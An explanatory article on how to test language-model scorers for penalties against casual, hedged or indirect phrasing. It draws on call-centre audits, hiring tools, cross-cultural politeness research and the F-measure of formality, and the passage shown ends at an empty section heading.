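# Testing language models for penalties against informal register and indirect communication styles

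## What is being tested, and why does it matter?

Tests for style penalties check whether a language model treats the same content worse when a person phrases it casually or indirectly. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to interpret and produce language; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Suppose a company uses a model to mark its customer service agents' work from call transcripts. An agent might answer a caller with either "I can help you with that" or "Let me see what I can do for you". Should the mark depend on which reply the agent chose?

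The two replies come from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), an audit of models that score calls. The three researchers, who work at the call-centre software company Observe.AI, class "I can help you with that" as direct and "Let me see what I can do for you" as deferential. They hold that an objective scorer should judge the agent's performance the same way in both cases. For many scorecards that seems right. One of their example questions is "Did the agent greet the customer?", and the answer does not depend on which reply the agent used. But suppose the company also wants to know whether the agent confirmed that the problem could be solved. "I can help you with that" does confirm it, more or less, while "Let me see what I can do for you" promises only an attempt. A model that marked the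 deferential reply lower on that question would be reading the words correctly. So nobody can tell whether different marks are fair without also knowing what the company wants to measure.

### Where models already do the scoring

A model evaluator is a language model that an organisation uses to score, grade or judge what a person said or wrote. Call centres have an obvious motive to adopt one, because human reviewers typically audit fewer than 5 percent of calls, as Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note, and a model can review them all. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and probate, uses one. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, relays a whistleblower's account, first published in the Guardian, of an OpenAI system that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives a percentage score. The firm rejected the whistleblower's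 claim that the system is oppressive, but confirmed that AI reviews all its customer conversations and said that this helps managers support and coach staff.

Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 52% of employers polled by the software vendor Greenhouse already use structured AI interviews. The poll covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. As a vendor, Greenhouse has an interest in a high figure, but *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) also says that employers now widely use AI to assess interview answers that applicants submit online with no interviewer present. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to employers about their methods. The ICO's *Key findings* describe tools that score written interview answers and transcripts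 of spoken ones, and tools that evaluate the language and tone of a candidate's speech to predict personality.

Schools and examination boards use model evaluators too. The Center for Assessment (2026), an American non-profit that advises on testing, reports that large language models now supplement older automated systems in scoring essays, short answers and spoken responses. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) describe a year in which their British company, No More Marking, used both AI and human judges to assess children's writing.

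However, not every automated scorer is a language model, and news reports often don't say whether a particular system is one. Government Technology describes New Jersey's plan to grade state-test essays with an AI system that learns from human scorers' marks on practice tests, but that description would fit older scoring software equally well. It is also unclear whether language models power the sentiment analysis (software that rates the emotional tone of a conversation) now common in British call centres. Experiments on language models apply to such systems only by analogy.

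### Informality, error and dialect

Register is a way of using language that fits a situation. The same person writes one way to a court and another way to a sister. Informal register is casual language, with contractions, slang and colloquial phrases. Other features of language often appear with it, and a test has to distinguish it from them. The table below shows versions of one message from a customer who wants a shop to trace a late parcel, changing one feature at a time as far as English allows.

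| Feature | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal register | "My parcel has not arrived. Please trace it." | The version for comparison |
| Informal register | "Hi, my parcel hasn't turned up. Please track it down." | Casual wording, standard grammar |
| Grammatical error | "My parcel have not arrived. Please trace it." | The verb does not agree with its subject |
| Non-native phrasing | "My parcel has not arrived until today. Please trace it." | A fluent speaker would write "still has not arrived" |
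| Dialect | "My parcel has not arrived. It needs traced." | A regular construction in Scottish English |
| Indirectness | "My parcel was due on Monday." | The shop must infer both the problem and the request |
| Hedge | "I think my parcel has gone astray. Please trace it." | "I think" softens the statement |
| Deference | "I am sorry to trouble you, but my parcel has not arrived. Please trace it." | The writer apologises for imposing |

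The informal message is grammatical. An error breaks a rule the writer is trying to follow, and even a careful formal letter can contain many errors. Non-native phrasing may contain errors, or it may only sound unidiomatic, as when a learner carries over a pattern from another language.

Dialect is also distinct from informal register, because it has its own rules. Linguists use "register" for variation that depends on the situation and "dialect" for variation that depends on the speaker. Someone from Glasgow can say "it needs traced" both in a formal meeting and in the pub. The two categories sometimes overlap. Some speakers use "ain't" deliberately to sound casual, while for others it is ordinary home speech.

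These distinctions matter for the design of a test. If a researcher makes a text "informal" by adding slang, misspellings and dialect forms such as "ain't" together, and a model then gives it a lower mark, the lower mark has at least three possible causes. An examiner might well be able to justify deducting marks for spelling but not for dialect.

Formality is also a matter of degree, and linguists have not agreed on how to divide the scale. In their call transcripts, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues move only from "I apologize for the inconvenience" to "Sorry about that", and they require both versions to remain professional. A message full of slang is much less formal than either. Two studies of informality can therefore test rather different things.

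### Indirectness, politeness and doubt

Indirectness means leaving part of the intended meaning for the listener to infer. How much people leave unsaid varies with culture. Research on this variation usually starts from the anthropologist Edward Hall's contrast between high-context communication, which relies on shared background, and low-context communication, which puts the meaning into words.

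Indirectness and politeness can each occur without the other, though people often assume that indirect speech is polite. For example, "Please trace my parcel" is direct and polite, while "Some shops manage to deliver on time" is indirect and rude. Deference is a form of politeness in which the wording marks respect for the listener or avoids imposing on them. It can also accompany a direct request, as in the table.

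Mayilvaghanan and colleagues separate several of these features, using different comparisons to vary directness, politeness markers ("Can you" against "Could you please"), formality, and the intensity of expressions of sympathy. The separation is incomplete because their directness comparison sets direct phrasing against deferential phrasing, so an agent who becomes less direct also becomes more deferential. If a model scored those versions differently, the comparison could not show which change was responsible.

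Hedges raise a further difficulty. A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a statement, and a speaker may use one out of doubt or out of politeness. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, a benchmark for models that judge job interviews, distinguish four types:

- lexical hedges, such as "I believe" and "perhaps";
- modal qualifiers, such as "might" and "could";
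- approximators, such as "sort of" and "relatively";
- uncertainty markers, such as "it seems like".

People may use the same hedge for different reasons. An engineer who has checked the logs three times may tell a senior colleague "I think the disk is full" to avoid sounding abrupt, while another may say the same thing as a guess. Drawing on earlier research into how women and men speak, Kharchenko and colleagues argue that hedging often reflects a learned way of communicating, since differences in hedging persist when researchers control for confidence and expertise. They add that how people respond to hedging depends on the setting. Scientists value hedges in research writing, whereas interviewers often take them as a sign of uncertainty.

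A defender of the model could point out that an interviewer isn't foolish to infer from "I think" that a candidate is less sure, because some people who say it really are. But the interviewer is wrong to treat the hedge as proof of ignorance or to let it outweigh a correct and complete answer.

### What counts as a style penalty

A style penalty is a lower score or worse treatment that results from style when the content is the same. It is rarely visible in ordinary records, because customer service agents who speak casually and get lower marks may also be newer to the job and solve fewer problems. Researchers therefore build counterfactual pairs, two versions of a text meant to differ only in the feature being tested. They might replace "I apologize for the inconvenience" with "Sorry about that" in the transcript of a real call, then give both versions to the same model. Suppose the model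 gives the formal version 84 points and the casual version 78. If nothing else differs and the gap is more than random variation, the style penalty is six points.

Such a penalty usually falls on communication that departs from the dominant norm, the style an institution expects and rewards. In many job interviews, the norm favours "I led the project" over "I suppose I helped to lead the project". The norm need not be formal. A company that wants its agents to sound like friends could reward "Sorry about that" and mark down a more formal apology.

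Whether a penalty is a fault in the scoring depends on the construct, the term in educational testing for the quality an assessment is meant to measure. A feature is construct-irrelevant when it is not part of that quality, like neat handwriting in a mathematics examination. ETS, the American testing organisation, points out that grammar and style are part of the construct in many language tests, but that in tasks about argument and reasoning they are often only indirect signs of good writing. The same essay may therefore deserve a lower mark for its chatty tone in a test of business correspondence but not in a test of historical reasoning.

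A consistent scorer can still be wrong. Christodoulou and Wheadon distinguish reliability, which is whether repeated marking gives the same result, from validity, which is whether the result measures what the examiner intends. In their extreme example, an AI that measured only the length of an essay would be highly reliable but would reveal little about the quality of the writing. A model that took six points off every informal answer would likewise be reliable without being valid.

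### Where a penalty can fall

A penalty is most visible in a score or grade. Call centre scores feed into pay and promotion, so losing a few points can cost a worker money. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) interviewed union representatives at eight British call centres, who told them that metrics from sentiment analysis can affect the variable part of pay by up to 40 per cent. Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation. Managers and software developers typically assure staff that the software analyses only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that tone or accent might count as well. Their suspicion is not evidence of a penalty, but it shows why a test is useful, since a worker who sees only a final score cannot work out what lowered it.

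A penalty can also change a decision, such as whether an applicant goes on to the next round. This depends on how close the applicant is to the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80, losing six points turns an acceptance into a rejection for someone who would have scored 84, but changes nothing for someone who would have scored 95. Human review might catch some of these cases, and Greenhouse, the vendor behind the poll of employers, recommends that a recruiter check the scores before anyone advances or is rejected. However, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which is based on evidence from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are probably relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement.

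Third, a penalty can affect the quality of help a user receives. One person writes to a chatbot, "I have had tightness in my chest since yesterday." Another writes, "chest's been kinda tight since yesterday". They have the same symptom and need the same advice. A more relaxed tone in the reply to the casual message would not be a penalty, and the user may prefer it. But if that reply left out the warning to seek medical care, the user would be worse off. This kind of penalty is probably the hardest for the affected person to notice, because each user sees only the answer to their own wording and has no score to dispute.

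### How a style penalty can reach a group that nobody names

A model can disadvantage a group without any information about who belongs to it, if it penalises a style that the group uses more often than other people do. Kharchenko and colleagues call such features linguistic shibboleths, after the biblical story in which the Gileadites identified Ephraimites by how they pronounced the word "shibboleth". Removing names and photographs from an application does not remove a shibboleth, because it is part of the answer itself. A model that marks down "uncertain" language also appears to be judging quality, and a manager who reads its explanation will find no mention of sex, class or origin.

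The size of a group's disadvantage depends on the penalty and on how much more often that group uses the penalized style. In the simplest case, it is the product of the two. Suppose a model takes six points off each indirect answer, and 50 percent of one group's answers are indirect, compared with 30 percent of another's. The average gap between the groups is then 6 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 1.2 points. If both groups used the style equally, there would be no gap, however heavy the penalty. Even a light penalty can produce a noticeable gap when only one group uses the style.

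Actual differences in usage between groups can be modest. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men 20.32, a difference of about 9 percent. A penalty for each hedge would then affect women slightly more than men on average. The heaviest hedgers of either sex would lose most, but a comparison of group averages would hardly show the effect on them.

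## What has cross-cultural research found about indirect and formal speech?

A penalty for indirect answers harms a group in proportion to how much more often its members answer indirectly. Since the 1970s, anthropologists, linguists and psychologists have tested common beliefs about which nationalities are indirect, such as the belief that Japanese and Koreans speak indirectly while Germans and Americans speak directly. They have found some differences between languages and countries, but many are small, and several appear only in certain settings.

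### Hall's high-context and low-context cultures

The belief owes much to *Beyond Culture* (1976), in which Edward Hall contrasted high-context and low-context communication. Hall's definition of context included both the physical setting and what the people involved already know. Two surgeons who have worked together for years may need only the word "Now", whereas a surgeon with a new assistant has to name the instrument.

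Hall applied these terms to whole cultures as well as to single messages. He placed Japanese, Chinese and American Indian cultures towards the high-context end, and American, German and Scandinavian cultures towards the low-context end. He reasoned that people who are closely involved with one another share a lot of information, so they can be brief and still expect others to understand, while people who lead more separate lives have to spell things out. Hall allowed for exceptions, noting that Japanese people sometimes switch to a pointedly low-context manner.

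Hall based the country list mainly on his own experience. Oliver (2016), in *From Class to Culture*, traces Hall's outlook to years of working with Navajo and Hopi people, African Americans and Micronesians, often as their supervisor, and to a post at the institute where the US State Department trains diplomats. Hall wrote for general readers and gave few details of his methods. He did not sample speakers in each country and measure how much they left unsaid, so the list is best read as an experienced observer's hypotheses. Oliver also notes that Hall usually treated a culture as a nation and paid little attention to differences of class, region or sex within it.

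Later writers nevertheless treated the list as established. Peter Cardon (2008), in *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model*, examined 224 articles from journals of business and technical communication. Articles on intercultural communication cited Hall's model more than any other framework, but few researchers had tested its claims. Their results often failed to support the model, particularly on directness. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond culture or beyond control?*, reviewed research that classifies countries as high-context or low-context. Most of it relied on inadequate evidence, and its findings often conflicted. They concluded that the classifications are flawed or, at best, very limited.

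The ranking of nations lacks support, but neither review undermines the distinction between messages. A shop infers more from "My parcel was due on Monday" than the words state. Holliday argues in *‘High-context’ small cultures everywhere* that the labels continue an old Western habit of imagining the East as passive and bound by tradition, in contrast to a flattering picture of the West. That may help explain why the labels became popular, but a ranking made from a bad motive can still be accurate, so the reviews of the evidence are the more damaging criticism.

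### Politeness as the protection of face

People may leave something unsaid because they share background with the listener, or because saying it might embarrass the listener or impose on them. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory on the second reason, first in an essay (1978) and then in their book *Politeness* (1987), using examples from English, Tamil (spoken in southern India) and Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico).

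They start from face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep, an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face has two sides. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish for other people's approval. A request threatens the listener's negative face because it presses them to do something, while a criticism threatens their positive face. Brown and Levinson proposed that three factors set the weight of such a threat:

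W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the act is considered in that culture. Asking a sister for a pen weighs very little, while asking a new manager for a week off weighs a lot. Nobody can measure these quantities in real units, but the formula expresses the claim that they add up and that speakers respond to the total. Two societies could both follow it and still sound different, for example if people in one consider a lift home a trifle and people in the other consider it a serious favour.

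As the weight rises, speakers choose more cautious strategies. Suppose an employee wants a lift to the station from a colleague. The bluntest option, which Brown and Levinson call bald on record, is "Give me a lift to the station." With positive politeness, the employee appeals to friendship: "Be a pal and run me to the station." With negative politeness, the employee shows reluctance to impose: "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly give me a lift?" An off-record request only hints: "The last bus has gone, and it's pouring." The colleague can then offer or not, and the employee can deny having asked for anything. If the weight is too great even for a hint, the employee says nothing.

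According to this theory, how indirect someone is depends as much on the relationship and the favour being asked as on the speaker. The same employee might ask a sister bluntly but hint to a director. A scorer who sees only the text usually has to guess all three factors.

The Japanese linguist Sachiko Ide (1989), in *Formal Forms and Discernment*, objected that Brown and Levinson treat politeness as a strategy individuals choose to reach a goal, whereas much Japanese politeness follows social convention. Japanese grammar has no neutral form, so a speaker has to use a plain or polite form even for a remark that threatens nobody. "Today is Saturday" would typically end in the plain "da" to a close friend and the polite "desu" to a teacher. Ide called this kind of politeness *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment", because the speaker recognises the relationship between the two people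 and uses the form that convention attaches to it, rather than choosing a form to soften the remark.

Defenders of Brown and Levinson can reply that the theory does include deference, as a kind of negative politeness, and that speakers also use Japanese forms strategically. People switch between plain and polite endings with the same listener, for instance to sound closer for a moment. Ide accepted that both strategic politeness and politeness required by convention exist in Japanese and in English, so the dispute is partly about which is more basic. Her point still limits what anyone can infer from deference, because a form that convention requires reveals little about how confident or warm the speaker is.

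### One request on a nine-step scale

In the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House, Gabriele Kasper and their collaborators had speakers of different languages perform the same task so that the languages could be compared. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as requesting or apologising. *Requests and apologies* (Blum-Kulka and Olshtain, 1984) set out the project's framework, and the book *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989) gave the main results.

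Participants filled in a discourse completion test, a set of short written dialogues, each with one turn missing. In one dialogue, a student needs to cook for guests, but a flatmate has left the kitchen in a mess. The flatmate's reply, agreeing to clean up, is given, so the missing line has to be a request. Other dialogues vary the relationship between the speakers. In one, a police officer wants a driver to move a car.

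Coders then picked out the core of each request, setting aside greetings and reasons, and placed it on a nine-step scale. The table illustrates the scale with one request to a shop.

| Step | Type of request | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imperative | "Trace my parcel." | Direct |
| 2 | Naming the request | "I am asking you to trace my parcel." | Direct |
| 3 | Naming it with a hedge | "I would like to ask you to trace my parcel." | Direct |
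| 4 | Stating an obligation | "You will have to trace my parcel." | Direct |
| 5 | Stating a wish | "I want you to trace my parcel." | Direct |
| 6 | Suggestion | "How about tracing my parcel?" | Conventionally indirect |
| 7 | Question about ability or willingness | "Could you trace my parcel?" | Conventionally indirect |
| 8 | Strong hint | "My parcel was due on Monday." | Hint |
| 9 | Mild hint | "I have stayed in all week." | Hint |

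Step 7 is literally a question about what the shop can do, but English speakers immediately recognise it as a request. With the hints, the shop has to work out the request, and the mild hint doesn't mention the parcel. Adding "please" or an apology doesn't change a request's step, because the coders recorded such softeners separately. "I'm terribly sorry to trouble you, but please trace my parcel" is therefore still at step 1. The scale separates deference from indirectness, and a good test of a language model has to do the same.

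According to *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, a later dissertation on Japanese and English requests, conventionally indirect requests were the most common kind in every language the project studied, and hints were the rarest. The languages differed mainly in how often people made direct requests. In the 1989 book, Blum-Kulka and House compared five groups. Argentinian Spanish speakers were the most direct, followed by Hebrew speakers, and Australian English speakers were the least direct. German and Canadian French speakers fell in between. Directness also varied by situation within each language.

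That order is hard to predict from the popular view that English speakers are plain-spoken. In an English-speaking office, "Could you send me the report?" is the norm, and "Send me the report" can sound rude. Researchers testing departures from the norm in English may therefore need to look at imperatives as well as hints. If they call a group of people "indirect" without naming the step on the scale, readers cannot tell which departure they mean.

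The dissertation also raises two doubts about the project. It concentrated on Western languages, and its written questionnaire may be unsuitable for Japanese because it does not capture how people negotiate in conversation. In conversation, someone can mention a late parcel, pause, and let the other person offer to trace it. In the completion test, the respondent has only a single line. The test could therefore easily undercount hints, most of all in communities that rely on them.

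### Is more indirect also more polite?

Brown and Levinson rank hints above apologetic requests in their order of strategies, which suggests that speakers become more polite as they become less direct. Blum-Kulka (1987), in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, tested this by asking speakers of Hebrew and English to rate requests for indirectness and politeness. In both languages, they rated hints the most indirect but questions such as "Could you…?" the most polite. She argued that a polite speaker has to avoid pressing the listener and also make the meaning clear. A hint avoids pressure but leaves the listener to work out what the speaker wants.

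Brown and Levinson could answer that they ranked strategies by how much each reduces the threat to face, and that raters who judge sentences on paper, with no relationship at stake, are judging something else. Even so, the ratings suggest that when a model under test scores a hint below a polite question, it may be reacting to a loss of clarity that human readers notice too.

*The role of linguistic indirectness and honorifics in achieving linguistic politeness* (Byon, 2006) notes that Anglo-American researchers have claimed that politeness and indirectness rise together in all languages, but that work on other languages has called this claim into question. Korean speakers can show respect through honorifics, which are verb endings and words that mark the standing of the listener or of the person under discussion. With the right ending, a fairly direct request can still be respectful. If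 a researcher translates that request into English, the ending is lost and the request may look brusque. A model that penalises the translation is then reacting to brusqueness that was not in the Korean.

### Vague answers in Madagascar

Researchers often use four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how listeners understand indirect speech. Speakers should give as much information as the occasion requires, say only what they have grounds to believe, keep to the point and be clear. When an answer doesn't meet these standards, listeners look for a reason. If someone asks where a friend's mother is and hears "She is either in the house or at the market", an English listener will usually conclude that the friend doesn't know which.

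In *The Universality of Conversational Postulates*, Elinor Ochs Keenan (1976) reported that people in a village in Madagascar did not usually take a vague answer as a sign that the speaker knew nothing more. News was scarce there, and people who had some gained prestige by keeping it to themselves. Villagers also avoided making definite claims, since these might bring blame on them or their families.

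One reply is that Grice described what listeners presume until they have reason to think otherwise. The villagers knew that people guard information, so they took a vague answer as caution, but they still reasoned from the gap between what the friend said and what the friend could have said. Keenan also wanted to keep the maxims, and proposed that researchers use them to find out when people in a given community expect full information. On both views, whether a vague answer suggests that the speaker is uninformed depends on local expectations. An evaluator makes that inference whenever it treats a non-committal answer as a lack of knowledge.

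In earlier work on the same community, Keenan (1974) reported that men prized indirect speech and avoided open confrontation, while women were blunter and did much of the haggling at market and the open criticism of neighbours. A general description of the Malagasy as indirect would therefore have been wrong about the women in this village.

### What people report about their own speech

Psychologists have mostly used questionnaires. *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values on Communication* (Gudykunst, Matsumoto and colleagues, 1996) surveyed 753 students: 283 in the United States, 192 in Japan, 168 in Korea and 110 in Australia. The students rated their agreement with 158 statements about communication on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers derived eight communication styles from the answers. One was a tendency to be indirect or ambiguous,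 measured by statements such as "I communicate in an indirect fashion".

On that style, Americans averaged 3.41, Japanese 3.40, Australians 3.48 and Koreans 3.65, and the differences were not statistically significant. Several other styles did differ. For example, Americans described themselves as more open than Koreans did. Contrary to expectation, the American and Australian students viewed silence more favourably than the Japanese and Korean students did.

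How the students saw themselves was a better predictor of their communication style. Some people think of themselves mainly as separate and self-reliant (an independent self-construal) and others mainly as members of a group (an interdependent self-construal), though most do both to some degree. Scores on the two self-construals accounted for 13 percent of the variation in indirectness and 31 percent of the variation in how precise students said they were. Country accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in precision. Students with more independent self-construals reported being less indirect.

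These figures have several limitations. The Japanese students scored almost as high on independence as the American ones, so the samples may not have represented their cultures, and Gudykunst and colleagues say that they do not provide a fair test of claims about national culture. The analysis kept only about half of the statements, because each had to fit the same style in all four countries. A form of indirectness used only by Koreans would probably have been dropped. Students may also compare themselves with the people around them. A student who is average for Seoul might choose the middle of the scale even if she would sound unusual in Sydney, which could hide a real difference between countries.

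In *Styles of Language Use* (1997), Thomas Holtgraves found that undergraduates in Seoul scored higher than American undergraduates on both parts of his conversational indirectness scale, which the Koreans took in translation. One part measures how indirectly people speak, and the other measures how readily they look for hidden meanings in what others say. He also found that people with high scores were more likely to understand certain indirect remarks, and understood them faster, so the answers reflect more than how people see themselves.

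Other comparisons have had mixed results. Merkin (2009), in *Cross-cultural communication patterns*, found that Korean students reported more indirect communication than American students. Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025), in *Choosing One's Words*, used Holtgraves's scale at a Texas university and found no overall difference between 56 native speakers of English and 32 native speakers of Korean. The Korean group was small and had spent an average of 4.4 years in the United States, so this is weak evidence against the result from Seoul. Berrios and colleagues also cite Hara and Kim (2004), who found no difference on the scale between Asian and Euro-American students in Hawaii, though there too an interdependent self-image was associated with more indirectness. *The Perceived Value of Direct and Indirect Influence Strategies*, a study of 138 American, 41 Japanese and 44 Korean students, reports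 that all three groups named direct strategies as their first choice for influencing someone and indirect ones as a last resort.

Part of the disagreement may come from leaving out the setting. In *Conversing Across Cultures*, Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues (2003) asked people to complete Holtgraves's scale with one particular person in mind, either someone they met only at work or someone they met only outside it. In one of their studies, of 82 European American and 137 East Asian students at an American university, the two groups differed when the person was from work (the Americans averaged 2.94 and the East Asians 3.74) but barely differed otherwise (3.72 and 3.61). The researchers trace the Americans' lower scores at work to a Protestant tradition of keeping personal feelings out of work. The scores do not test that explanation, but an earlier study with business students in three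 countries showed the same gap at work.

A further study removed nationality from the comparison by surveying 151 employees of two American-owned companies in Thailand, all of whom said they were equally fluent in Thai and English. Those who happened to receive the questionnaire in English reported being less indirect at work than outside it, while those who received it in Thai reported no such difference. The return rate was 83 percent for the Thai version and 54 percent for the English one, so the two groups may have differed somewhat. Still, the result suggests that bilingual people can describe their style differently depending on the language of the question.

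Self-reports don't measure behaviour directly, and the one study by Sanchez-Burks and colleagues that gave people a task found a weaker result. Business students in the United States, China and Korea read a tactful note about an employee and estimated the ratings behind it. The true average was 3.14 out of 9. All the groups guessed around 6, and the Chinese and Korean students were no better than the Americans at inferring the low ratings. However, an American wrote the original note, and some of its idioms may have translated poorly.

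### Who learns the formal registers?

Formality also varies within countries, where researchers have focused more on class and schooling. More than a decade before Hall's book, the British sociologist Basil Bernstein drew a similar contrast within a single society. Speakers of what he called a restricted code rely on shared assumptions and leave much unexplained, while speakers of an elaborated code put their meaning into words. Bernstein argued in 1964 that everyone has access to a restricted code. Middle-class children, he argued, usually acquire an elaborated code too, but some working-class children have little access to it. Since schools demand the elaborated code, those children start behind. Oliver shows that Hall's two terms closely match Bernstein's, and that Hall left out the question of class when he turned to culture.

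Bernstein said that neither code was better in itself, but many readers took him to mean that working-class children could not reason abstractly. The American linguist William Labov attacked that conclusion in *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969). He compared a Harlem teenager's tight argument in nonstandard English with a college-educated man's wordy and qualified one, and argued that the second merely sounded more intelligent. Labov's criticism does not refute a narrower claim, that schools reward a register which some children hear at home and others meet mainly in class.

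In interviews in New York, Labov (1966) found that people of every class moved towards more prestigious pronunciations as the situation became more formal, though they started from different points. Class therefore does not divide people neatly into formal and informal speakers either. Labov studied accent, so his findings may not apply to word choice, but they are a reason to expect that a person's casual messages are a poor guide to how they would write a job application.

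An institution can be more indirect than the people it serves. In *Ways with Words* (1983), Shirley Brice Heath described a Black working-class community in the Carolinas where adults usually gave children plain orders. At school, a teacher might ask "Is this where the scissors belong?" and mean "Put the scissors away." Children who were new to such questions could miss the order and appear disobedient. They were used to step 1 of the request scale, while the dominant norm at school was at step 8.

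Honorifics, too, have to be learned. Most native speakers of Japanese pick up everyday polite forms early, but companies send new recruits on courses to learn the more elaborate honorifics of business. Cynthia Dunn (2011) studied such courses and described trainers teaching adult native speakers both the correct forms and phrases that soften a request. Someone who has never worked in an office may therefore be courteous in daily life but struggle with the register of a business call, and it would be odd to call them less polite or less Japanese for that.

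Honorifics also count against the idea that Japanese is vague. Pizziconi reports in *Stereotyping Communicative Styles in and out of the Language and Culture Classroom* that trainee teachers of Japanese, most of them native speakers, often call the language ambiguous. She finds this puzzling because Japanese has exceptionally many ways to mark the speaker's attitude to a statement or to the other people in the conversation. Japanese speakers can leave a request unstated while being explicit about their relationship with the listener, which English speakers rarely are.

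### What a test designer may infer about groups

Even when two countries differ in average indirectness, nationality is a weak predictor of how indirect a particular person is. Gudykunst and colleagues found that Korean students scored an average of 0.24 points higher on indirectness than American students, but scores within each country had a standard deviation (typical spread around the average) of about 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Korean student would be more indirect than a randomly chosen American student about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the countries did not differ.

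The gap may well be larger in some settings. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues' results on workplace communication make it plausible that East Asian applicants hint more than Americans do in job interviews, so it is reasonable for a designer to investigate. However, a test that varies only the directness of an answer can only establish a penalty for indirectness. To claim that the penalty disadvantages Koreans, the designer also has to know how often Korean applicants give indirect answers in that kind of interview and in the language of the interview. The Thai study suggests that people's answers in English may be a poor guide to their answers in their first language, and vice versa. The designer also needs to record schooling and occupation, since a difference between two national samples could come from comparing graduates with people who left school at sixteen.

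A designer can test for a style penalty by collecting real answers, coding each one for directness and formality, and asking applicants about their background separately. This approach also includes Americans who hint at what they mean at work. They would lose the same marks as anyone else who does so, but a comparison of nationalities would miss them. If the designer instead tells the model that the speaker is Japanese and leaves the words unchanged, any change in the score would be a reaction to the label. Writing "Japanese-style" answers from a description such as Hall's has a different problem. A model's low marks for those answers could show a real style penalty, but the answers might resemble nothing that Japanese applicants say.

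## How are formality and indirectness measured?

Test designers who collect real answers have to code each one for formality and directness, and those who write counterfactual pairs have to check that the "informal" version is less formal than the other. Researchers do this by counting words, by training models on people's ratings or, increasingly, by asking a language model. Several of these methods work much better on long texts than on the one-line replies that many tests use.

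### The F-measure

The best-known formula for formality comes from *Formality of Language* (Heylighen and Dewaele, 1999). The paper distinguishes surface formality, which is attention to form for the sake of convention, as in a ceremony, from deep formality, which is attention to form so that nobody can misunderstand. The formula is intended to measure deep formality. For example, a stranger who finds a note reading "I'll see him tomorrow" learns very little from it, while "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999" is longer but means the same thing to everyone.

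Words such as "I", "him" and "tomorrow" are deictic, meaning that what they refer to depends on who is speaking, where and when. Rating every word in a language for this quality would take years, so Heylighen and Dewaele go by word class. They count nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles as formal, and pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections as deictic. Verbs fall in the second group because their tense points to a time and their ending to a subject. Conjunctions count towards neither. The formula is:

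F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is the percentage of the text's words in that class, so F ranges from 0, if every word is deictic, to 100, if every word is formal.

On large samples, the results agree well with intuition. In Dutch, newspapers score 68, scientific texts 66, novels 52 and speech 42. In a small French sample, the president of the republic scored 52 in an interview and 58 in an address to the nation.

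Deep and surface formality do not always rise together, however. Among learners of French in informal conversation, men scored as more formal than women (45 to 39), yet they more often dropped "ne", the negative particle that careful French keeps. Heylighen and Dewaele expect surface formality to follow deep formality in most cases, but a test for style penalties often concerns surface formality alone, and the formula misses much of that. For example, "I apologize for the mess" and "I apologize for the inconvenience" both score 60, because "mess" and "inconvenience" are both nouns.

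### Two apologies

The F-measure's result for a pair like the one in the call-centre audit, "Sorry about that" and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused", depends on how the researcher or the software classifies two of the words.

| Text | Doubtful word | Formal words | Deictic words | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry about that" | "sorry" as an adjective | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 66.7 |
| "Sorry about that" | "sorry" as an interjection | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 33.3 |
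| "I apologize for the inconvenience caused" | "caused" as a verb | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50 |
| "I apologize for the inconvenience caused" | "caused" as an adjective | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 66.7 |

A grammarian could defend any of these choices. "Sorry" is an adjective if the reply is short for "I am sorry about that", but on its own it works as an interjection. "Caused" is a verb form, but here it describes a noun, as an adjective does. If "sorry" is tagged as an adjective and "caused" as a verb, the casual reply scores as more formal, 66.7 to 50. If both are tagged as adjectives, the two replies tie. The longer apology scores higher only if "sorry" is tagged as an interjection.

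Each word makes up a third of the shorter reply, so reclassifying one moves the score by 33 points. Dutch speech and Dutch newspapers differ by only 26 points. Heylighen and Dewaele say that a text probably needs a few hundred words for the measure to be even minimally reliable, and that scores for single sentences should be used only as illustrations. They also restrict comparisons to texts in the same language.

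The formula can also score a hint as more formal than a plain request. This contradicts the theory behind it, which treats language as less formal when the listener needs context to understand it. "My parcel was due on Monday" scores 67, while "My parcel has not arrived. Please trace it." scores 12.5 because almost all its words are verbs, pronouns or adverbs, which lower the score.

A researcher with several hundred pairs can get around the length problem by joining all the casual versions into one text and all the formal versions into another, then comparing the two scores. This shows whether the rewriting worked on average, but not which pairs it failed in. Scores may also differ slightly between software packages. The R function *formality* divides by the number of words in the eight listed classes, whereas the original formula divides by all the words in the text.

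### Vocabulary and word length

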